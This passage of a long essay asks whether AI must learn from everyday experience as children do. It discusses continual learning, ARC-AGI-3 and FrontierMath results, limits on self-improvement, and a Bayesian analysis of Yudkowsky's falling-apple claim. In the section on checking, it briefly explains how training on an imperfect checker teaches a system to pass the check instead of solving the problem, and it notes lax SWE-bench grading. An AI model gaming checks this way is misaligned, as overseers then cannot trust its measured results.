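The quality of the notes made a large difference. When Mistral Large used a memory that another model, Sonnet, had built, its success rate rose to 28.9%. With the same fixed weights, it performed much better than it had with its own notes. Part of the difficulty is working out what is worth writing down.

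Notes can also interfere with one another, so a model can forget even when its weights never change. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, one method repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions and kept the versions that worked best. This raised the model's score in finance by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the same process moved on to biology.

The share-price test is closer to the problem of learning from weak patterns over a long time. The model studied company reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Methods that rewrote instructions or kept a written playbook failed to improve predictions for later years. The method that retrained the weights while pulling the model towards its earlier answers raised accuracy from around 50% to about 62%. This is weak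 evidence for a general conclusion, because only a few later years were left to test by that point and a market that mostly rises or mostly falls is easier to predict. Still, weak patterns that show up only across hundreds of cases may be easier to store in weights than to write down.

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) also found that updating a model's weights worked better than in-context learning. Their agents met each scenario only once, as people usually do, and stored it for replay. Weight updates led to less forgetting and helped more with later scenarios, though the researchers tested this on only one task.

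### Working out an unfamiliar game

The best evidence for the other side comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games assume only basic ideas of the kind that core-knowledge theorists attribute to infants. Scores depend on whether the player finishes and how few actions it needs.

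When the benchmark was released, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models, 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised paper. Newer models did no better at first. The blogger ddxgz reported in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. Anyone who thought fixed networks could not learn from new experience could have cited these scores as evidence.

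GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used the standard harness, the same software that connects every developer's models to the games. The harness carries forward only the notes a model selects. Astra developed its own compact shorthand for notes on where things were, what the controls did and which steps it planned next.

Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which preserved the model's reasoning between moves and condensed older parts of long conversations. The previous OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on the standard harness. The Decoder attributes that low score to the harness discarding the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing old material tripled Sol's scores. Some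 of Sol's apparent inability to learn was therefore due to losing its earlier reasoning. But memory does not explain Astra's whole advantage. On the standard harness, which TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out is the fair comparison, Astra still scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%.

Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, taken the median number of actions among those who completed it. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than machines even once machines could solve the games. In March, Dupoux and colleagues had suggested comparing how many attempts people and machines need to learn a new video game. Within six months, Astra did better than people on a closely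 related measure, even though its weights were fixed.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a deployed model can't learn anything new, but it doesn't show that in-context learning can replace a child's way of learning over months or years. The people in the tests attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, or roughly ten minutes each. Everything a player needs to learn is in the game, and ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals and lack the complexity of the real world.

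The standard harness keeps notes only within a single game, so the score does not measure whether playing a hundred games makes the next one easier. A child at home isn't told where one task ends and the next begins. She may eat something at lunch and feel ill that night, or notice only after many visits that her grandmother gets tired in the afternoon. To learn from these experiences, she has to connect events that are far apart in time and surrounded by irrelevant ones.

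Months of experience would also be far too much to fit in a model's input. At one 300-token picture a second, a million-token input fills up in 56 minutes. Three months of fifteen-hour days would produce about 1.5 billion tokens, so the model would have to reduce its experience to less than a thousandth of its original size, often before it could know which details would matter.

Astra's results on the two harnesses suggest how difficult this selection is. With the same reasoning setting, it scored 98.6% when the software preserved its reasoning and 62.7% when it had to rely on its own notes, even in games that take a person about ten minutes. The gap could grow over months, or better note-taking could close it. Models improved so quickly on the standard harness in 2026 that the present gap is a poor guide to their eventual ability.

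## Would an inability to learn from raw experience limit what AI can do?

Even if a network could never learn from a year in a family home what a toddler can, this would limit AI in general only if broad capability depends on learning from everyday experience. Over the past decade, several people have argued for something close to that view. Their reasons differ, and most of them had in mind something weaker than a permanent barrier.

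### Does every mind need a childhood?

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski explicitly compared AI to children in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned that a machine might reach human intelligence and then quickly improve itself far beyond it. Cegłowski's "argument from childhood" is that intelligent creatures start life helpless and need years of contact with the world and other people to become intelligent. A machine might develop faster, but events in the world take seconds or longer, and the first AI would have only people to learn from, at human speed. He added that more intelligent animals have longer childhoods, so people might have to look after a young AI for decades.

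François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, argued in 2017 that a mind's intelligence depends on the environment it develops in. He pointed to children who grew up without human company and never learned to speak. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) quotes him as writing, "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape." He thought a superhuman brain in a human body, living an ordinary modern life, would probably achieve no more than a clever person does.

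In reply, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that neglected children show what a human brain needs, and that a machine may need something else. Human children have always grown up around other people, so natural selection did not favor brains that could manage without them. The visual parts of the brain also need light to develop properly, but nobody concludes that everything they do comes from the environment.

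Yudkowsky agrees that a general learner needs some experience before it can solve a particular problem, but argues that it may need very little. One of his examples is a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. After M heads and N tails, a learner that knows nothing about the coin can use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance of heads as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). Over 200 tosses with 146 heads, its predictions would have a total penalty of about 172 bits, compared with about 168 for a learner that knew the odds from the start. The example shows that a mind's need for experience isn't enough evidence that it needs decades of it. But a family home is far more complicated than a coin, and the example doesn't show how much experience a machine would need there.

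His other example is AlphaGo Zero. It learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, and in three days it became far better at Go than any person. However, a computer can play Go as fast as its hardware allows, while Cegłowski was talking about experience that nobody can speed up.

Pooling experience across machines is a better answer to him. A child has only one body, but many copies of a machine can learn at once. If ten thousand household robots each worked ten hours a day, they would collect 100,000 hours of experience daily, about six times the waking life of a four-year-old. Their maker could train one network on all of it and copy the weights back to every robot. Yudkowsky notes that each new person, by contrast, has to start from scratch, and that people working together combine their knowledge slowly because they have to talk. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player,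 beat thousands of players who coordinated online to play a single game against him.

Pooling gives a machine more experience per day, but it doesn't make results arrive sooner. A million copies could compare a million treatments for back pain, but they would still have to wait a year to see which patients were well after a year. Cegłowski's argument therefore has some force where results are slow. Even there, only the first machine needs the long childhood, because later machines can start with what it learned.

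### Common sense and the film test

In *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (AI Impacts, 2019), the computer scientist Ernest Davis said he would be surprised if AI matched human ability in all areas within 50 years. He said nobody knew how to give a computer a basic commonsense understanding of the world or how to represent the meaning of a sentence or a scene, and he thought the field lacked a good theory of learning. He thought deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was unlikely to solve these problems without "a major turnaround", and he expected decades of work even after that.

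Davis's argument was about the methods of the time. He didn't claim that common sense has to come from a childhood, and he gave examples of what would impress him, such as a program that could watch a film and answer questions about it.

In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro could answer questions about the plot of a 44-minute silent film by Buster Keaton, including details a viewer could easily miss. The same model did much worse with everyday video. *HourVideo* (Chandrasegaran et al., 2024) tested it on recordings of 20 minutes to two hours from adults' head cameras. It chose the right answer out of five 37% of the time, compared with 85% for people. This may be because a film director selects what the audience needs to see, while most of a recording of someone cooking dinner is irrelevant to any particular question.

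Developers have released several generations of stronger models since then, so 37% is a poor guide to what the best ones can do in 2026. Models met at least a modest version of Davis's test only five years after he proposed it. They were large networks trained on curated text, pictures and video, the approach he had doubted. This is good evidence that a machine can acquire some common sense without anything like a childhood. It's weaker evidence about the common sense a person uses when carrying a full tray past a dog, which involves acting as well as answering questions.

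### Can a machine go beyond what people know?

Relying on human data could also keep AI close to what people already know. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman at most of them. They think developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will have. Existing text also doesn't include proofs that nobody has found yet.

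Human judgement can impose a similar limit. If experts decide which of a model's answers to reward, the model can't learn to prefer an idea that the experts fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from results instead. For example, someone who eats a cake can report how it tasted, while an expert who has only read the recipe has to guess whether it's any good.

AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about a hundred thousand proofs that people had written in a formal language. It then generated a hundred million more by attempting proofs and using a proof-checking program to test whether each step was valid. This suggests that a system that starts by imitating human data may get past the limits of imitation by practising.

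*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) found a similar effect in simulated tasks. Its agents tried alternatives to the actions in human demonstrations and learned from what happened next. In a simulated online shop, agents with an eighth of the demonstrations did better than agents that had only imitated the full set. In a simulated household, agents needed half the demonstrations to do better than those imitators.

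According to Physics World, Silver has compared this way of learning to a baby exploring its world. But AlphaProof learned in a formal system with exact rules, which is very different from a baby's world. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a common type of training in which the rewards may come from the environment, but people still choose the tasks and build the environment. If Silver and Sutton are right, a machine needs experience of its own to go beyond human knowledge, but that doesn't mean the experience has to be unselected.

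### Why checking matters so much

Practice of this kind depends on an accurate check. Suppose a system makes many attempts at a problem and trains on those that a checker accepts, which include every good attempt and 5% of the bad ones. If half the attempts are good, about 95% of the accepted ones are good too. If only one attempt in a hundred is good, the checker accepts about five bad attempts for every good one, so about 83% of the new training data is wrong. The system then learns to pass the check instead of solving the problem. Harder problems therefore need a more accurate checker, because good attempts at them are rarer.

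Proof-checking programs make essentially no such mistakes, and many other mathematical problems have answers that are either right or wrong. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* (2026) gives this as one reason for AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Five years earlier, OpenAI's researchers celebrated when a model scored 55% on a test of basic arithmetic problems, on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%.

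FrontierMath, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a much harder test. Tier 4, its hardest part, originally had 50 problems, some of which could take a specialist several days. In July 2025 the best model got 6.3% of them right, according to Wolf (2025) in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had scored 98%. The software company Vellum gives a more exact 97.6%, which matches 40 correct answers out of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. Within days, Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

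The test changed during those fourteen months. In November 2025, Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text to reason about each problem, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026, it corrected twelve of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These corrections explain little of the rise. The 2025 score corresponds to three correct answers out of 48. Even if all nineteen faulty problems had been impossible, three correct answers would have been only about 10% of the remaining 29.

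OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has access to many of its problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* checked whether this access had helped an earlier OpenAI model. That model solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the ones it couldn't. This shows no sign of an unfair advantage, though each group had fewer than 30 problems.

Unsolved problems are still much harder. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. These results are little evidence that a lack of childhood experience held the systems back, since mathematicians, who had that experience, hadn't solved the problems either. Mint reports that an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved one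 of the Millennium Prize Problems and several hundred other open problems.

Mathematics is therefore the clearest counterexample to the idea that advanced reasoning requires a child's way of learning. But it is also an unusually favourable case, because a mathematician can work out whether a theorem is true by reasoning alone. Finding out how slippery a particular floor is, or whether customers will like a new restaurant, also requires observation.

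### Where practice is scarce

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that this difference limits what AI can do, because AI systems become good at what they have practised and AI companies lack the data to give them practice at most things. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects AI that improves itself in isolation to keep getting better at its developers' tests without getting much better at anything else.

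For most tasks, he says, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the task. Programming is the main exception, because the code that programmers publish is the work itself. There is no comparable public record of how people negotiate a ceasefire or persuade investors to fund a company. He thinks better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because even a model that learned a thousand times more from each example would have no examples to learn from.

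This last step is too quick, because a new employee also starts with no data about the job and learns it by doing it. A machine that learned as quickly could do the same, so sample efficiency matters most in these situations. Reed anticipates this reply and doubts that researchers shut inside a data centre could develop such a learner, because they would have no realistic variety of problems to test it on. They could test it on unfamiliar games, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed that a model with fixed weights can already learn those quickly. It is unclear whether that skill carries over to a negotiation, and a better score on the games wouldn't show whether it does.

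Reed's example of a misleading test is SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. The people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that its automatic graders accept. If checking is that unreliable in programming, it is likely to be even less reliable in management or politics.

Simulation helps where people know the rules well enough to write them down. Reed complains that Claude writes well about the card game Dominion but doesn't play it very well. That is a weakness of training on text, and self-play could probably cure it, since a computer can run the game and count the points. His stronger example is markets. A simulator can't predict what customers will buy if they won't know themselves until somebody offers them the product.

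Robots are in between, because the laws of mechanics are well known but the details of a kitchen are not. Developers have trained robot hands in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. But if simulated cups are slightly rougher than real ones, a robot that practises with them may learn a grip that drops real cups. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems trained in simulation never progressed from closed problems with exact rewards to the open-ended problems of real life.

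In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses robotics to show how poor sample efficiency limits AI. He observes that a person can learn within hours to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control. If a person can do useful work with the arm, its motors and joints are good enough, and the missing part is the software. He says that developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations and that even this is too little for complex, open-ended tasks.

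A million hours of demonstrations is more than sixty times the waking life of a four-year-old, so robots lack data only because present learning methods need so much of it. The comparison is rough, since the demonstrations cover many different robots and may leave out much of what a hand feels. Still, it is the best argument that the difference between children and machines limits AI now. A robot that could learn as well as a toddler would need no more demonstrations than developers already have.

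More experience might be enough even without a better way to learn from it. Carmakers already pool driving data from whole fleets, and robot makers could do the same once their robots were useful enough to sell. Reed suggests that AI companies could also build factories and pay the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He thinks this would be slow and expensive, and progress would still depend on activity in the real world.

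### What inefficient training costs

Patel accepts that machines learn inefficiently but denies that this necessarily makes them less useful. Training a machine on every public program in the world can be worth the money because the cost can be spread over billions of sessions, whereas nobody would hire a programmer who had to read that much before starting work.

Suppose teaching a model a new skill costs $100 million. That is ten cents a use if people use the skill a billion times, but $10,000 a use if only one company needs it and uses it ten thousand times. Inefficient learning therefore matters much more for rare tasks, such as understanding one factory's ageing machinery, than for common ones. Many jobs include both kinds of task. Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, partly because their work often involves problems unlike those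 in the training data.

Reed sees the same pattern in how companies add skills to their models. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. One engineer there typically spends a week on a single failure of a leading model. Reed doubts that anyone can reach superintelligence by fixing failures one at a time, at a week each. But a thousand engineers could fix about 50,000 failures a year at that rate, and AI systems may take over some of their work. The process would be slow only if the failures were nearly endless or kept changing, as Reed expects in a real economy.

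Machines may gain less than people do from a long period of work, even when they have an exact score to aim for. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) studied programming contests that have no perfect solution, so entrants can keep improving their scores for days. In the one contest where it compared people and AI agents over the same period, the ten best people eventually overtook the agents. One contest is weak evidence, and newer agents may do better over long periods, but the result suggests that a lack of clear feedback isn't the only thing limiting machines.

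### Could AI research remove the limit?

Patel says AI companies plan to handle the tasks that training can't cover in advance by automating AI research and having the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. If this worked, the present weakness would last only until researchers, human or automated, found a better learning method.

The human brain shows that a method for learning from raw experience can exist, as Byrnes argues from the gap in how much data children and machines use. Cegłowski himself accepts the main steps of this argument: thinking minds exist, most people regard the brain as ordinary matter, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. The brain's method might still be hard to find, or work badly on the chips that companies use.

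One big advantage in the search is that researchers can measure part of what they are looking for by comparing how well two methods learn from the same text, as Kim and colleagues did. An automated researcher could run thousands of such experiments, though each one takes computing power and time. Reed is sceptical, and cites researchers who attribute most past gains in efficiency to better data. Another reason for doubt is that a method might predict text well and still be unable to learn a job.

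Researchers have been wrong about how quickly methods would change. Chollet had long criticised language models for failing at unfamiliar puzzles. In December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 did well on the first version of his benchmark, he called it a "step-function increase" in AI capabilities and said it could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not (quoted on Simon Willison's weblog). He was judging one model, and his statement doesn't contradict what he had written about environments in 2017, but it shows that a forecast that assumes machines will keep learning as they do now can go out of date within a year.

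### A ceiling, a slower advance or no limit

An argument for a permanent limit on AI needs two strong premises, that some important ability can be gained only by learning as a child does and that no machine could ever learn that way. The brain is strong evidence against the second, unless it has some property that engineers can never reproduce. None of the critics discussed here defends a permanent limit on AI as a whole. Davis was talking about decades, Reed says superintelligence is possible, and Silver and Sutton expect their approach to produce it. Chollet came closest in 2017, when he expected civilisation eventually to create superhuman AI but denied that such an AI could design one greater than itself.

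If there were such a limit, the progress of self-improving AI would speed up for a while and then stall at whatever the AI could not learn. By then it might still be far better than any person at mathematics, so a limit would not by itself make AI harmless or unimportant.

The case for a slower, uneven advance assumes only that many valuable skills depend on information missing from present data, that some of this information takes a long time to collect, and that no better learning method will arrive soon enough to compensate. The first two assumptions are plausible for robotics, medicine and business. The third is a forecast, and nobody has strong evidence for it.

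On this view, AI could improve very quickly at programming and mathematics while other abilities lagged. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that we should expect such uneven abilities. It warns against taking a silly error as proof that a system lacks great ability, or an excellent score in one field as proof that it has broad ability.

Rapid self-improvement would then run into delays outside the data centre. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, including one year of waiting to see how patients fare. If AI did the other nine years' work a hundred times faster, that work would take about five weeks, but the whole project would still take 13 months. Making the AI another thousand times faster would save at most those five weeks. Cutting ten years to 13 months would still be an enormous change, and it would be slow only in comparison with forecasts of centuries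 of progress in a few months.

There are two arguments that AI faces no limit here. Machines might acquire every important ability without learning as a child does, by combining curated data, pooled experience and simulation. Or AI research might find a learning method as good as a child's, and machines could then collect whatever experience they still needed. AI's results in mathematics support the first possibility for abilities that need no new facts about the world, but its results in robotics so far count against it. As for the second, the human brain shows that such a learning method is possible, but nobody knows when researchers might find one for machines.

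Even then, rapid self-improvement would not necessarily follow. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the singularity hypothesis as the claim that AI able to improve its own intelligence will do so at an accelerating rate, until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Such acceleration requires each improvement to make the next one easier, or at least not much harder. Reed mentions two other possible obstacles, a shortage of computing power for experiments and diminishing returns on research. A machine that learned from everyday experience as well as a toddler does could still face both.

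## How much could a perfect learner get from a little ordinary experience?

A machine can learn only what its observations reveal, however good its method. Yudkowsky accepts this, but thinks the limit is so far beyond human ability that people misjudge how much a machine could learn. He argued this in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008).

The story is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to flicker, one each second, and each flicker gives one binary digit, or bit. The flickering stops after seven weeks and about 4.2 million bits. After ten years of study, researchers are left with two main explanations. The message is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that changes according to fixed rules. Then a second message starts. Its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional space and look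 nothing like the next step of any leading automaton. After the third message, the researchers have to make a major correction to the physics they have worked out, and by the fifth they can predict almost everything.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass. But he adds that general relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's mechanics, only "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". He is claiming that the machine would take the theory seriously, not that it would know the theory to be true. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a reply by a pseudonymous computer scientist, leaves out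 these qualifications when it quotes the claim.

### Counting evidence in bits

In Bayesian reasoning, a learner starts with odds between two theories, called the prior odds, and updates them according to how well each theory predicted what happened. Suppose theory A starts at odds of 1 to 1,024 against theory B. If A gave an observation twice the probability that B did, the odds improve to 1 to 512, and the observation has supplied one bit of evidence for A. The general formula is:

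evidence in bits = log₂(probability under A / probability under B)

Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, ten bits of evidence bring A and B to even odds. A theory that starts at odds of 1 to 2ᵏ needs k bits.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that, on average, a yes-or-no observation can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. A surprising result can eliminate more, but surprising results are rare. To pick out one of about a million equally likely theories, a learner therefore needs at least 20 such observations on average.

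His model of a perfect learner is Solomonoff induction, which considers every theory that a computer program can express. Each extra bit in a program halves the theory's starting weight, and the learner updates all the weights after every observation. This would take unlimited computing power. Such a learner would be considering general relativity before the first frame arrived, so the claim that it would consider the theory is nearly trivial. The more interesting question is how much the apple would raise general relativity's weight relative to its rivals.

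If a program for general relativity were 1,000 bits longer than one for Newton's gravity, 1,000 bits of evidence for relativity would bring the two level. A small webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels takes up about 7.4 million bits, but these count as evidence only where the theories make different predictions. If both theories give an observation the same probability, the ratio of the probabilities is 1 and the observation supplies zero bits of evidence. A million such observations also supply zero, however long the learner thinks about them. Even in Yudkowsky's story, ten years of thinking left two explanations, and it took new data to decide between them.

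Usually the predictions do differ slightly, but measurement errors hide the difference. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, generated data from known formulas, added random errors and had a program search for the original formula. When the errors were small, the program found it. Above a certain level of error, a simpler formula gave a more economical description of the data, so no method could have identified the true one from the data alone. For a formula with one adjustable number, their approximate threshold can be rearranged to give the number of observations a learner needs:

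N ≈ 2Δ × (s/d)²

Here s is the typical measurement error and d is the typical difference between the predictions of the true formula and its simpler rival. Δ is the evidence needed to overcome the rival's initial advantage, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the errors double, the learner needs four times as many observations.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Suppose a camera takes a frame every tenth of a second and each pixel covers one millimetre. An apple released at the first frame has fallen 49 millimetres by the second and 196 by the third. If the three positions are y₁, y₂ and y₃ and the time between frames is T, the acceleration is:

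a = (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁)/T²

This gives (196 − 98 + 0)/0.01, or 9,800 millimetres per second squared, the familiar 9.8 metres per second squared. If each position could be wrong by half a pixel, the errors could add up to 2 millimetres in the numerator, so the answer could be wrong by up to 0.2 metres per second squared, or 2%. At 30 frames a second, T² is nine times smaller, so the possible error rises to 18%. Smaller pixels reduce the error in proportion.

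So three frames can give a good estimate of the acceleration, but you need a fourth to test whether it is constant, because some constant acceleration will fit any three positions exactly.

Newton's theory predicts that gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple gets closer to the Earth's centre. Over this fall, the apple would move only about 2 nanometres further than it would under a constant pull, which is 1/500,000 of the width of a pixel.

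General relativity is even harder to detect. Its predictions for an apple near the ground differ from Newton's by less than one part in a billion, so over this fall the difference is at most about 0.14 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom. Rounding to the nearest pixel gives a typical error of 0.3 millimetres. By the formula above, one bit of evidence would take about six trillion measurements, or 20,000 years of video at ten frames a second. Even that assumes the errors average out perfectly and the learner already knows the Earth's mass and size. Without knowing these, the learner could explain the same fall using Newton's theory and a slightly heavier Earth.

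A computational physicist who blogs as titotal made a broader case against Yudkowsky's claim in 2023. He took it to mean that the machine would give general relativity a fairly high probability, though he acknowledged other readings. He agreed that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a great deal, perhaps including that objects exist in three dimensions, but argued that the returns then diminish fast, since the 2,001st frame adds little to the first 2,000.

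He also lists other explanations for the fall. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might naturally accelerate downwards. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture, so a learner that prefers simple theories has reason to rank it lower. Einstein's route to general relativity began with the observation that steady acceleration has the same effects as gravity inside a small closed cabin. A better camera in such a cabin would therefore not help a learner tell a spaceship from a planet.

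Newton's law implies that two apples falling side by side attract each other, so watching them fall would even seem to count against it, because they don't visibly move together. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each of them less than a hundredth of an atom's width during the fall, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder.

titotal reveals at the end that both of his example pictures, an apple and a field of grass, were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither theory of gravity. A learner that has seen only a few frames must also allow for the possibility that they were made this way.

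These arguments refute the strong version of Yudkowsky's claim, but not the claim as he worded it. He could reply that general relativity is mathematically simple enough to rank close to Newton's theory from the start. That may be true, but its high rank would then come from the learner's preference for simple mathematics, and watching the apple would have added almost nothing.

A learner can also have the wrong theory and still predict well. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues found that when errors in the data were too large to identify the true formula, the program's predictions were still about as accurate as possible, because the errors mattered more than the choice of formula. A robot that assumes everything falls with the same acceleration could catch an apple as well as one that uses general relativity. It would make mistakes elsewhere, such as in predicting the clocks on navigation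 satellites, which gain about 38 microseconds a day because of relativity.

### What a complete search found

Researchers have tried something close to Yudkowsky's ideal on real data. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) describes a program that generates every possible formula up to a certain length from a small set of operations, so it can't overlook a simple formula as a human scientist might. It scores each formula by adding the information needed to write it down to the information needed to record its errors, then picks the one with the lowest total.

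The program received 32 measurements of how fast the universe was expanding at different times. Cosmologists describe this expansion with the Friedmann equation, which follows from general relativity. The program found 38 formulas that scored better than the Friedmann equation. The best was simpler and, by this method of scoring, 1,240 times as probable, a difference of about ten bits. With data from 1,590 exploding stars, 36 formulas still scored better, and the best was 136 times as probable.

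Desmond does not conclude that the cosmologists are wrong. The winning formulas give nearly the same curve as the Friedmann equation over the period the data cover, so the choice between them depends on simplicity. In a similar study of how galaxies rotate, the researchers also tested the program on artificial data made from a known formula. The program still favoured formulas that behaved differently from the true one where gravity is weakest. So even an exhaustive search can strongly favour the wrong formula when there are too few data or they cover too narrow a range.

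### Starting with a library

Prior knowledge can make up for some of the missing evidence by changing the odds a learner initially gives each theory. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2025) explains that these starting odds stay fixed while the evidence grows with each observation. So they matter most when data are scarce and hardly at all in the long run, unless the learner gave the true theory zero probability at the start.

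*Priors for symbolic regression* (2023) shows how text can supply these odds. The researchers trained a simple language model on 161 scientific equations, most of them from physics textbooks, and used it to estimate how plausible a formula was before they looked at the data. Desmond illustrates the benefit with sin(x) + sin(y) and sin(sin(x + y)). Both use the same operations, so counting symbols can't separate them, but physicists often add sines and rarely nest them. *Symbolically regressing dark matter halo profiles using weak lensing* (2026) applies the same kind of model to the distribution of dark matter.

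A machine that has read a whole library starts with far better odds. Suppose physics books raised the odds of general relativity from 1:2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1:8. The machine would then need only three more bits to reach even odds. The other 997 bits would have come from other people's observations and reasoning. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues similarly that inductive bias, or built-in knowledge, must also have a source.

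The essay agrees with titotal that the pictures lack the necessary information, and compares the problem to guessing the sex of a third sibling from the sexes of the first two. But its main argument is that even if the pictures did contain enough information, extracting it might take too many computing steps. For example, a map of 200 cities contains enough information to determine the shortest route through all of them, but there are about 10³⁷² routes to try.

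This example is weaker than it looks, because a clever method can rule out most routes without trying them. In 2006, researchers found a route through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. The essay's other example, cryptography, is better, since a coded message can contain its full meaning and still be impractical to decode. A real machine will need more data than a perfect learner with unlimited computing power, but nobody knows how much more.

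### Experiments and waiting

Experiments can create situations where theories that usually agree make different predictions. Henry Cavendish did this in 1798 to measure the attraction between lead balls. He hung small balls near large ones of about 160 kilograms and shielded them from draughts. titotal points out that nobody does that kind of experiment by accident.

General relativity also predicts that a clock runs faster the higher it is, by about one part in 10¹⁶ for every metre, while Newton's theory predicts no difference. In 2010, physicists in Colorado detected this with two atomic clocks whose heights differed by only 33 centimetres. The same effect occurs in the room with the apple, but a machine could watch that room for years without detecting it unless somebody brought in clocks that precise.

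Some evidence also takes time to appear. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, by 43 arcseconds a century (about a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory can explain. If astronomers could measure the orbit's direction to within one arcsecond, they would have to wait more than two years for the extra turn to exceed their error, and 23 years for it to reach ten times their error. Thinking a million times faster would not shorten the wait, but better instruments or old records would. Urbain Le Verrier, who announced the discrepancy in 1859, used observations going back to 1697.

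Titotal thinks an AI could have worked out the laws of physics much faster than people did, but only if it had the same experimental results.

### How far below a child's experience is the limit?

Nobody seems to have estimated how little experience a perfect learner would need to gain all of a child's abilities. Yudkowsky thinks people are enormously far from the limit but gives no figure, and he would bet that even a superintelligence won't come close to it. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* says it would be no surprise if people were about as efficient as possible, or if they weren't.

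Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that an adult English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, of information about the language, mostly about what words mean. At roughly 4 bits a word, about 3 million words of text contain that much information. That is about a sixtieth of Patel's figure of 200 million words for an adult.

This very rough estimate suggests that people might be able to learn a language from far fewer words than they get. Much of the information in a sentence is about the speaker's day rather than about English, so a learner with only text would need more than 3 million words. Seeing what people are talking about or having useful inborn expectations could reduce that number.

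Children show that their abilities can be learned from the amount of experience they get, given the biases they are born with. If a machine needs a hundred thousand times as many words to learn the same thing, the reason can't be that a child's experience contains too little evidence, unless the machine lacks biases or other experience that the child has. Better learning methods could therefore still let machines learn from far less data, though not less than the minimum that any learner would need.
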